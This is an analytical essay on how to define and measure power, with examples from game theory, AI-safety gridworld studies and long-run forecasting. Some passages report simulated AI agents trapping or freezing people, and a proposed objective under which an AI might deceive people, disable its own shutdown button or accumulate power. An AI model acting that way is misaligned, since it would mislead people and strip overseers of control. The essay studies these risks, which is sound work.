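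Political campaigning often works in a similar way. Suppose the chance that the government closes the reactors equals the campaigners' share of the two sides' total spending. If each side spends 50 million dollars, the chance is 50 per cent. A funder gives the campaigners another 50 million, which raises the chance to 67 per cent. The nuclear industry then doubles its own spending, and the chance goes back to 50 per cent. Together, the two sides have spent an extra 100 million dollars without changing the chance of closure.

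The funder was right that the grant would add about 17 points if nobody responded, and an industry lobbyist who made the same calculation for his own side would also have been right. But adding the two estimates would greatly exaggerate what the two sides could achieve together.

Most gifts both help the recipient do more and give her an advantage over other people. An engineering degree may help someone build better bridges and also help her beat another applicant to a job. If a funder pays for one student's degree, both effects raise that student's salary. If it pays for everyone in the country, the bridges improve but the advantage over other applicants disappears. A trial with a few recipients can therefore overstate what the same programme would do for a whole population.

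### POWER with more than one player

POWER is the average of what an agent could obtain over many possible goals. In 2021, Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* tried to extend it to situations with more than one agent. The proposed definition holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, takes the best that a player could do for each possible goal, and averages the results.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The main theorem is that their POWERs add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only at a Nash equilibrium, where each player is making the best response to the others.

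Suppose Ana and Ben each put down a coin. Ana wins one dollar if the coins match, and Ben wins it if they don't. If both always show heads, the most Ana can get is one dollar. Ben could also get one dollar by showing tails instead, so their POWERs add up to 2, although there is only one dollar to win. If both toss their coins, neither gives the other a mistake to exploit, so neither can average more than half a dollar and their POWERs add up to 1.

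Stavrianos concluded that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at pursuing their goals. One commenter found this rather obvious, since playing better in a game with a fixed total leaves less for the other players. Alex Turner, who had supervised the project, replied that he hadn't believed the theorem at first, because he expected the players' total power to stay constant whatever they did. The coin game shows why he was wrong. But the theorem assumes that agents are competing for a fixed total, so it can't be used to show whether real people are. The two farmers weren't, since sharing the grain made both of them better off.

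Stavrianos suspected that the total would be highest if all the players had identical goals. This seems to hold only if they also coordinate well. If two colleagues want the same thing but both use an outdated file format, neither can improve matters by switching alone.

Turner also said that the theory did not cover commitments, so this early version of POWER left out one of the main ways people gain from having fewer options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off his steering wheel can force the other to swerve. Schelling's bargainers do something similar.

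Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER for two simulated agents in a maze of 31 cells, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They trained the human agent on many randomly chosen goals and then froze its behaviour. Next they trained the AI agent against it, because they assumed a powerful AI would learn so quickly that human behaviour would seem fixed by comparison. The two agents' goals were statistically unrelated.

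They then checked whether the positions that gave one agent high POWER also gave the other high POWER. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two agents' POWERs rose and fell together perfectly, and −1 would mean that one always fell as the other rose.

| How far ahead the agents planned | Correlation when they could share a cell | Correlation when they couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Not far | −0.54 | −0.45 |
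| Very far | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents couldn't share a cell, short-sighted agents had a common interest in keeping out of each other's way, which reduced conflict. But far-sighted agents came into more conflict. The AI agent had its highest POWER in positions where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This effect appeared fairly abruptly as the agents planned further ahead.

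The set-up may exaggerate how much people with unrelated goals would conflict. Each agent received its own random reward for every combination of the two agents' positions, so the human agent cared where the AI agent was standing even when neither could block the other. Most people trying to reach the kitchen don't care which chair a stranger is sitting in. The human agent also never adapted to the AI. Still, the experiments show that an agent can benefit from trapping another agent without having any goal that concerns that other agent.

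### Helping one person in a shared room

Some researchers hope to make robots helpful by having them increase a person's *empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that someone's actions can carry about what happens next. Someone with four doors, each leading to a different room, has 2 bits of empowerment, because she can choose any of four results. If every door instead drops her into one of the four rooms at random, she has 0 bits, because her choice of door doesn't affect where she ends up.

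A robot that increases a person's empowerment can help her without guessing what she wants. Clearing a blocked doorway helps her whether she wants to go to the kitchen or the garden, but other people may live in the house too.

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied what happens to others who share the actor's world. It simulated three agents on small grids: a user, a bystander and an assistant that helped only the user. The user and the bystander each earned a reward by reaching a goal, and neither lost anything when the other succeeded. The first version of the study used four hand-designed grids. In one, the assistant left a box in a hallway and blocked the bystander's way. A later revision covered 400 randomly generated layouts.

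They defined disempowerment by comparison. Let J(assistant) be the total empowerment that the bystander can expect over time when the assistant is present, with later moments counting for less. Let J(reference) be the same total with some reference assistant in its place. The bystander's loss is:

D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. So a bystander with plenty of empowerment may count as disempowered if she would have had more under the reference assistant, and someone with almost none might not count if the assistant made no difference.

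The researchers also proved a theorem about trade-off actions, which increase the user's empowerment by at least some amount and reduce the bystander's by at least δ. Suppose the assistant takes η more of these actions than the reference assistant would, again counting later ones for less, and everything else it does differently adds at most ε to the bystander's empowerment. Then the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever ηδ is greater than ε.

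With η = 3, δ = 0.5 and ε = 1, for example, the bystander loses at least 0.5 overall. If ε were 2, the theorem wouldn't determine whether she loses overall. The theorem is close to a restatement of the fact that someone who loses more than she gets back is worse off. But it does show the importance of checking how often the assistant blocks a narrow corridor in a room, since the corridor alone isn't enough to disempower anyone.

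### From 27 to 96 per cent

Yang and colleagues compared an assistant that increased the user's empowerment with one that worked towards the user's inferred goal. They tested four levels of ability, with 100 layouts for each, and counted the layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
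|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each rate has a standard error of 2 to 5 percentage points. The difference between the assistants could easily be chance in the first two rows, but it is much too large for that in the last two. The assistant's goal therefore mattered most when the assistant was highly capable.

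Greater ability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. When an assistant that increased empowerment became able to move any box, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant then had more ways to help the user and was less likely to harm the bystander by accident.

When the assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps, the one pursuing the user's goal disempowered her in almost every layout. Yang and colleagues think it treated her movements as interference and froze her to stop them. The assistant increasing empowerment already assumed that she would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her. Its rate of disempowering her was 4 points lower than without freezing, a difference well within the margin of error.

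These explanations are hypotheses, but the recorded behaviour shows that an assistant can do harm in several ways. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, an assistant rearranged boxes to leave one narrow gap and then stood in it. Both stayed where they were because they had no reason to move, not because they were trying to hurt the bystander.

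In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that trapped her. This counted as disempowerment because the reference assistant moved at random and would sometimes have freed her by accident. If the reference had been a room with no assistant, she would have been trapped either way, and the assistant would not have counted as disempowering her.

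So the rates depend on the choice of reference. A random assistant is a strange standard for judging a hospital robot, because we would probably want to know how the patients would do with no robot, or with a careful nurse. It is an even stranger standard when the assistant can freeze the bystander, because a random assistant would sometimes do so for no reason, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless by comparison.

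Both simulated people followed fixed programs for finding the shortest path to a goal, whereas a real bystander might ask the robot to move, learn to avoid it or switch it off. That could end the problem quickly or start a struggle that hurts the user too. The grids measured only five cells by five, and the program that generated them started the user where boxes could trap her while keeping most other boxes out of the bystander's way. The study also counted any loss to the bystander, however small. It shows that helping one person can easily disempower another without anyone intending it, but we can't use its percentages to predict how often this would happen in homes.

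One remedy is to have the assistant increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference to it in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander earned more reward but the user earned less. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each person's interests should count. The researchers weighted them equally and acknowledged that there is no correct answer.

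### Taking away the last choice

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a more elaborate way to combine many people's power. They wanted an objective for AI systems that protects human power without requiring the systems to guess what anyone wants.

Their measure starts with a wide range of goals that a person might have. For each goal, it estimates the probability V that she could achieve it, given what she knows, the mistakes she is likely to make and how other people behave. In the version they tested, they square these probabilities and add them up:

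X = the sum, over her possible goals, of V²

If she can choose either of two outcomes with certainty, X is 1 + 1 = 2. If she instead chooses between two coin tosses, each with a different pair of outcomes, there are four possible outcomes. She can't give any of them more than an even chance, so X is 4 × ¼ = 1. Without the squaring, X would be 2 in both situations. Squaring reflects a decision to value reliable choices more than unreliable ones. Her power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of X, which is 1 bit in the first situation and 0 in the second.

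To combine everyone's power at a given moment, they calculate:

U = −(the sum, over all people, of 1/X)^1.1

A higher U, meaning one closer to zero, is better. Because each person contributes 1/X, an extra choice raises U much more if it goes to someone who has few choices. The exponent of 1.1 discourages the AI from letting people's power vary a lot over time.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose between two certain outcomes. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If an AI took away one of Ana's options, leaving her with no choice, and gave Ben a million options, the sum would rise to slightly more than 1, so U would fall. An AI that simply added up bits of power would favor this change, because Ben's power would rise from 1 bit to about 20 while Ana's would fall only from 1 bit to 0. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly so that no gain to one other person could make up for taking away someone's last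 choice between two options.

But the protection can fail when there are two other people. Suppose Cleo also starts with two options, so the sum is 1.5. If the AI takes away Ana's choice and gives Ben and Cleo eight options each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so U goes up. Using 1/X³ instead of 1/X would strengthen the protection, but gains to eight people could still outweigh Ana's loss. With any fixed exponent, the gains to a large enough group can outweigh it. Someone who thinks everyone has a right to some minimum of choice would have to add that right as a separate rule.

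Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, taking one option from a person who has many is worthwhile if it gives at least two to someone with the same number, or at least five to someone with twice as many. The researchers derive the formula's general form from principles such as treating everyone alike, but those principles don't determine the exponents. The researchers chose the exponents partly for the behaviour they would encourage in an AI. A society that cared more about equality could choose a larger exponent for 1/X, which would change these thresholds.

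Treating everyone alike also means ignoring what people would do with their power. A would-be dictator gets as much weight as a nurse with equally few options. Because the AI prefers equality, it has less reason to strengthen him once he is powerful, but it has a strong reason to help him while he is weak.

The formula might also encourage behaviour that few people would want. According to Heitzig and Potham, an AI using it might give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would leave them less able to achieve their goals. This resembles the case of the two farmers, who would have been better off without the forecast. An AI might also disable a button that would destroy it, because people would otherwise lose its help. And because the formula counts only human power, the AI might gain more power than the people it was helping.

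Heitzig and Potham have tested the approach only in a small gridworld with one human. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging evidence that an AI can help someone without knowing her goal, but the robot never had to decide whose power to reduce because there was only one person.

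Measures like these can show that someone has lost power even if we know nothing about her aims. If a hospital robot blocks a corridor so that a nurse can get past, a visitor on the other side loses some empowerment, and the loss is the same whether the nurse is carrying a defibrillator or her lunch. To decide whether the robot should have blocked the corridor, we would need to know what the nurse was carrying.

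## Does the study of long-run trajectories need a notion of power that is neutral about benefit?

Carl Shulman began his comment under Aird and Shovelain's post with a concern about the word "power", which he said people tend to use for a "fairly flexible ability to pursue varied goals (good or bad, wisely or foolishly)". Aird asked whether Shulman was worried about how the post used the word or about how people use power itself. The rest of Shulman's comment was about asymmetric tools, but this remark also suggests an objection to the post's definition.

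Someone who studies civilisation's long-term trajectory wants to know who will be able to steer it in two or three centuries. This is harder than judging a hospital robot, where one can at least find out what the nurse is carrying, because most of the people who will hold power in 2300 haven't been born and so have no plans yet for a resource to help with.

### An objection in four steps

Shulman didn't spell the objection out, and neither did the people who replied to him. A reconstruction might go like this:

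1. To forecast who will shape the future, we have to compare actors that want different things.
2. Power often outlasts the plans that people gathered it for.
3. We don't know what future holders of power will value.
4. If "power" already implies usefulness to the actor, we can't use it to explain why the actor benefits.

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, relied on something like steps 1 and 3 in a 2019 essay. Step 4 draws on Keith Dowding's argument for descriptive concepts of power. Step 2, and the use of all four steps against Aird and Shovelain's definition, are this report's reconstruction.

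The invented health agency, firm and would-be dictator show why actors are hard to compare. Without any gift, they have a 40, 30 and 5 per cent chance, respectively, of getting what they want, but these figures are a poor guide to who will shape the region. The firm could double its earnings and change little else, while the dictator, if he succeeded, would control the courts, the schools and the health agency. We could multiply each actor's chance of success by how much its plan would change, but then we'd need a scale of change that doesn't come from any of the three plans.

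Power most obviously outlasts a person's plans when it belongs to an office. Lukes and Haglund distinguish the power people have under the rules of an institution from the power they have through personality, strength or bargaining skill. A judge can declare a company bankrupt because other people accept the rules of his office, and his own wishes are not supposed to affect the decision. When he retires, his successor can do the same. Money can also outlast the plans of the people who provide it. If the anti-nuclear campaigners leave fifty million dollars to trustees who later come to favor nuclear power, the trustees can spend it on building reactors.

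Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* raises the problem of unknown values by asking whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. We can't ask this if "powerful" already means "good for the world". A benefit-neutral notion of power lets us ask the question, but it doesn't tell us who the powerful will be if we don't know anyone's plans.

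Step 4 is the weakest step against Aird and Shovelain. It works well against a definition that counts an actor as powerful whenever it gets what it wants, because such a definition confuses power with what Barry called luck. In Lukes and Haglund's example, Mexico may get what it wants more often than Costa Rica just because Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States.

Aird and Shovelain's definition has less of this problem, because a resource can help with a plan that still fails. But saying that a grant gave the campaigners power combines a fact about the grant with a fact about their plan. If they succeed, we can't tell from the word "power" alone whether the money would have helped almost anyone or happened to suit this campaign.

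### Can power be a purely descriptive word?

Dowding argued in 2012 that different definitions of power can suit different purposes but aren't all equally good. When two definitions compete to explain the same events, we should prefer the one that belongs to the better explanation. Some definitions explain the same things equally well and differ only in the moral judgements they carry. Dowding recommended making such concepts as non-normative as possible, so that moral and political disagreements come into the open.

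Suppose two people disagree about whether a newspaper owner should decide what his papers print. If "power" means control that nobody ought to have, the owner's defender has to deny that he has any, even though she agrees that he decides what they print. With a descriptive definition, both can say that he is powerful and then argue about whether he should be.

A neutral definition doesn't guarantee neutral use. Dowding gave the example of "moron", "imbecile" and "idiot", which psychologists once used as technical terms for people in particular ranges of IQ. Other people began using the words as insults, and psychologists now rarely use them. Since people both admire and resent power, "powerful" may not stay descriptive for long either, even if it is defined that way.

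Lukes and Haglund don't think a purely descriptive concept of power is possible. They argue that to say one person has more power overall than another, we have to judge whose outcomes are more significant. The most natural way to do that is to look at the effects on people's interests, which requires value judgements.

Suppose one official chooses the colour of two million school uniforms and another decides which two hundred patients get dialysis. The first affects far more people, but almost everyone would say the second has more power, because whether someone lives matters more than the colour of their uniform. Someone who studies long-run trajectories makes the same kind of judgement when she writes about who commands armies and ignores who designs postage stamps.

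Lukes and Haglund also argue that narrow definitions leave out important questions. Dowding had defined social power as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives. Lukes and Haglund reply that investors exercise power when their decisions put strangers out of work, even if the investors don't foresee it. This example is also a problem for Aird and Shovelain's definition, under which an investor's ability to ruin a distant town counts as part of his power only if ruining it would help with one of his plans. Someone choosing whom to fund could treat the ruin as a side effect, but a historian of the next three centuries would probably find that many of the largest changes were side effects.

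An aim-neutral measure of power can also overlook influence over people's beliefs. Lukes and Haglund quote Thomas Frank's account of Kansas, where supporters of repealing the estate tax often presented repeal as help for small farmers, although the very rich gained by far the most. If we count only what the farmers could do with their votes, we find that they were free to oppose repeal, but we miss who influenced their beliefs about it. An aim-neutral measure can cover this influence if we count changing other people's minds as one of the things an actor can do.

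But defining power by interests would create a different problem for forecasters. Lukes and Haglund say it would be odd to call something power if it leaves its holder worse off overall, since someone who always loses is hardly powerful. Like Socrates' definition, this view could exclude misguided actors such as the anti-nuclear campaigners, and a forecaster who ignored them would miss the main reason the reactors closed.

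Lukes and Haglund seem right that we need values to decide which outcomes are significant. This doesn't defeat Dowding's advice, because an outcome can be significant without being good. A war and a vaccination campaign can both change millions of lives, and people who disagree about whether a particular war was justified can still agree that whoever started it had a great deal of power.

### Influence to use later

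Christiano asked whether people could keep control of the future in competition with AI systems that don't share their values. He borrowed an idea from the mathematics of games. In some board games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If she had one, the first player could make any move, then follow her strategy himself, and both would win, which is impossible.

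Suppose AI systems with aims that no human shares control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the rest. Jessica Taylor argued that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same amount of resources and the same strategy as the AI systems. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, leaving humans with 99 per cent of the total.

Christiano called the premise the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy the AI systems use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain it a similar amount of *flexible influence*. If the AI systems get rich by investing well, for instance, people can make the same investments and keep the profits. The influence is flexible in that people can decide later what to do with it, which mattered to Christiano because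 humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

The argument depends on the notion of flexible influence, which is neutral about an actor's aims. If we measured each side only by its plans for the distant future, we couldn't compare a machine that wants paperclips with people who haven't decided what they want. If those people adopt the plan of keeping their options open until they know better, flexible influence helps them carry it out, so it counts as power in Aird and Shovelain's sense too. But this solves the problem only for actors who have adopted that plan.

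One reader questioned whether humans could copy the AI systems' strategies, because the AI systems would be pursuing one particular goal while the humans would have no fixed long-term goal to plan for. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might build huge wire factories, which would be of little use to people who later decided they wanted forests. Christiano replied that the assumption was precisely that good plans for affecting the long run can be translated into plans for acquiring flexible influence. He wanted to find out where the translation fails.

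Christiano's essay lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several of them depend on what actors want. A group with 1 per cent of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the holders of the other 99 per cent could not copy that strategy. People also care about things other than the distant future. If AI systems with 1 per cent of the resources spend everything on influencing that future and humans spend a tenth of theirs, the AI systems account for about 9 per cent of the total effort. Christiano saw this as a one-time advantage, and suggested that the majority might win some of it back by taxing savers.

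In 2013, Nick Bostrom used different terms that are also neutral about benefit, describing humanity's condition by its levels of technology, insight and coordination. He thought an ideal civilisation might have a great deal of all three, but that this doesn't mean more of any one is always good along the way. A civilisation that gets dangerous technology before it can coordinate may never reach the ideal. With these terms, we can say that humanity has become more capable without implying that it is better off. But they describe humanity as a whole, so we can't use them to say which actors are gaining on the others.

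### When values do some of the work

Both vocabularies separate what actors can do from what they want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a difficulty with this separation in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). He asked whether good values might lose a long competition even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. If a parent hires a guard to watch the children at night, the labour is the guard's, the values are the parent's, and the children are what the parent cares about. In a common picture of the future, AI systems do the labour and humans supply the values. In that picture, good values needn't be a handicap. Someone who wants to create happiness and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could compete in exactly the same way and differ only in how they used the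 resources they gained.

The exception that worries him most is what he calls "locust-like" values. An actor with these values wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Other actors can't copy this without destroying the resources they hoped to use. They also can't negotiate an end to the waste, as ordinary rivals might, because a locust-like actor doesn't consider it waste.

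A more familiar example shows how quickly such a difference can add up. Suppose one family owns 99 per cent of a valley's wealth and another 1 per cent. The first lives comfortably, and its wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. The second reinvests everything it can, and its wealth grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years the second family has about 9 per cent of the total, and after a hundred it has about 51 per cent. A neutral survey at the start would have accurately recorded what each family owned, but it would have been a poor guide to their later shares.

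The first family could copy the second by living on bread for a century and enjoying the money afterwards, which is the kind of copying Christiano had in mind. But if the first family cares about the people who would have to live on bread, it loses something it values by waiting, so the same strategy requires a greater sacrifice from it than from the second family.

Carlsmith gives several other ways values might affect who wins. Some actors won't lie or steal, and some have frail humans to protect. Others save money by not caring whether their descendants share their values, or save time by not reflecting on whether they are making a mistake. It may also be easier to persuade people to adopt some values than others.

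These considerations don't all favour bad actors. When an audience member raised this, Carlsmith accepted that an actor with bad values might have taboos or dependants too, and that choosing the locust as the rival was a little like cheating. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, so leaving the locusts alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. That is a guess about warfare between galaxies, but a locust's habits would help it less if its neighbours could easily keep it out.

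Carlsmith also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. A can also beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. So even someone who knew every actor's abilities and aims would need to know where they would compete before ranking them.

We can still leave aims out of the definition of power. In the valley, wealth and the habit of reinvesting were separate facts, and we needed both to make the forecast. A doctor records a patient's weight and diet separately for the same reason, even though diet affects weight.

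In other cases, an actor's power is harder to separate from its aims. Suppose warring countries trust a mediator because she has never lied to them and plainly hates lying. An aim-neutral measure of her power would include what she could bring about if she wanted to cheat. She might get away with it once, but if she became someone who wanted to cheat, the countries would soon stop listening to her. Much of her influence therefore depends on her values. Carlsmith himself suspects that actors don't divide neatly into a set of aims and an ability to pursue them, but he says that critics of the division need to offer an alternative that works.

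### What the definition was for

Part of the objection doesn't apply to Aird and Shovelain, because their notion of power is already neutral about benefit, so we can use it to ask whether powerful people will do good. But it depends on an actor's aims, so we still can't apply it to people whose plans we don't know.

Aird and Shovelain could also reply that they weren't trying to forecast anything. They say that working out precisely which actions improve the long-term future would require long-term predictions about complex and unprecedented events. They offer the framework as a middle way between endless analysis and acting at random. Someone deciding whether to run a workshop for AI researchers next month mainly needs to know what those researchers would do with what they learned, and their present plans are probably the best guide.

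This reply is less convincing for lasting gifts, such as an endowment or a seat on a permanent council, which will eventually pass to people the giver has never met. Economic growth raises a similar difficulty. Aird and Shovelain list it as a way to increase the power of many actors, including humanity as a whole, but humanity has no single plan that growth could help with.

Practical advice can also depend on a notion of power that is neutral about aims. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought recommends making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary. One good reason to do this is that nobody knows what later holders of the power would want.

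A third reply is that we can keep both notions. Dowding told Zan Boag in an interview that it's fine to choose a definition of power for one analysis without claiming that it holds everywhere and always. He added that scientists examined certain phenomena before they defined energy. Similarly, we can apply both notions to a case and see what each leaves out.

### A foundation that changes its mind

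Suppose an heiress leaves 200 million dollars to a foundation that will bring back the fish along a poor stretch of coast. The foundation acquires 40 per cent of the area's fishing licences, which it leaves unused, and a laboratory that counts the fish. In the fifteenth year, new trustees decide that the coast needs jobs more than fish and adopt a plan to build a port.

The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points each asset adds to each plan's chance of success. For simplicity, the contributions are additive.

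| What the foundation has | Restoring the fish | Building the port |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million dollars | 15 | 20 |
| 40 per cent of the fishing licences | 30 | 5 |
| The laboratory | 10 | 0 |
| All three | 55 | 25 |

If we describe only plan-relative power, the foundation's power falls from 55 points to 25 on the day of the vote, although it hasn't lost anything. This is useful to a donor, because it shows that the foundation now has little use for more licences and should perhaps be offered an engineer. But the foundation could still sell its licences to a trawler company the next morning, and a fisherman who saw only these figures might conclude that it had become less of a threat to him. He couldn't have seen the threat in the figures for the fourteenth year either, since they showed only that the foundation was well placed to restore the fish.

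An aim-neutral description would list what the foundation could do. It could keep two-fifths of the licences out of use or return them to use, pay for a port or a hospital, and publish its fish counts or keep them secret. The fisherman could learn from this list in the fifth year, long before the trustees changed their minds, that his living depended on them. But the vote doesn't change the list. Someone who had only the list couldn't explain why the foundation stopped protecting the fish, and a donor couldn't tell from it what the foundation needed.

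Using both descriptions, we can say that the foundation kept its abilities and turned them to a plan for which the licences hardly mattered. A forecaster in the fourteenth year could also consider which trustees might take over and what each group would do with the money, the licences and the laboratory. She would still have to decide which groups to include and how likely each was, as any complete measure of power requires. She could not learn from either description whether the port would be good for the coast, which depends on how much the jobs matter compared with the fish.

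Suppose that two years after the vote, the laboratory's scientists resign because they had joined to work on fish, and a shipping bank offers a 300-million-dollar loan it would never have offered the old trustees. The foundation's abilities have changed because its aims did, which is a small version of Carlsmith's complication. Someone who kept both records could see that the plan changed in the fifteenth year and the abilities in the seventeenth. With only the plan-relative total, they would see a fall and then a rise, and might think the foundation had lost a fortune and regained it.
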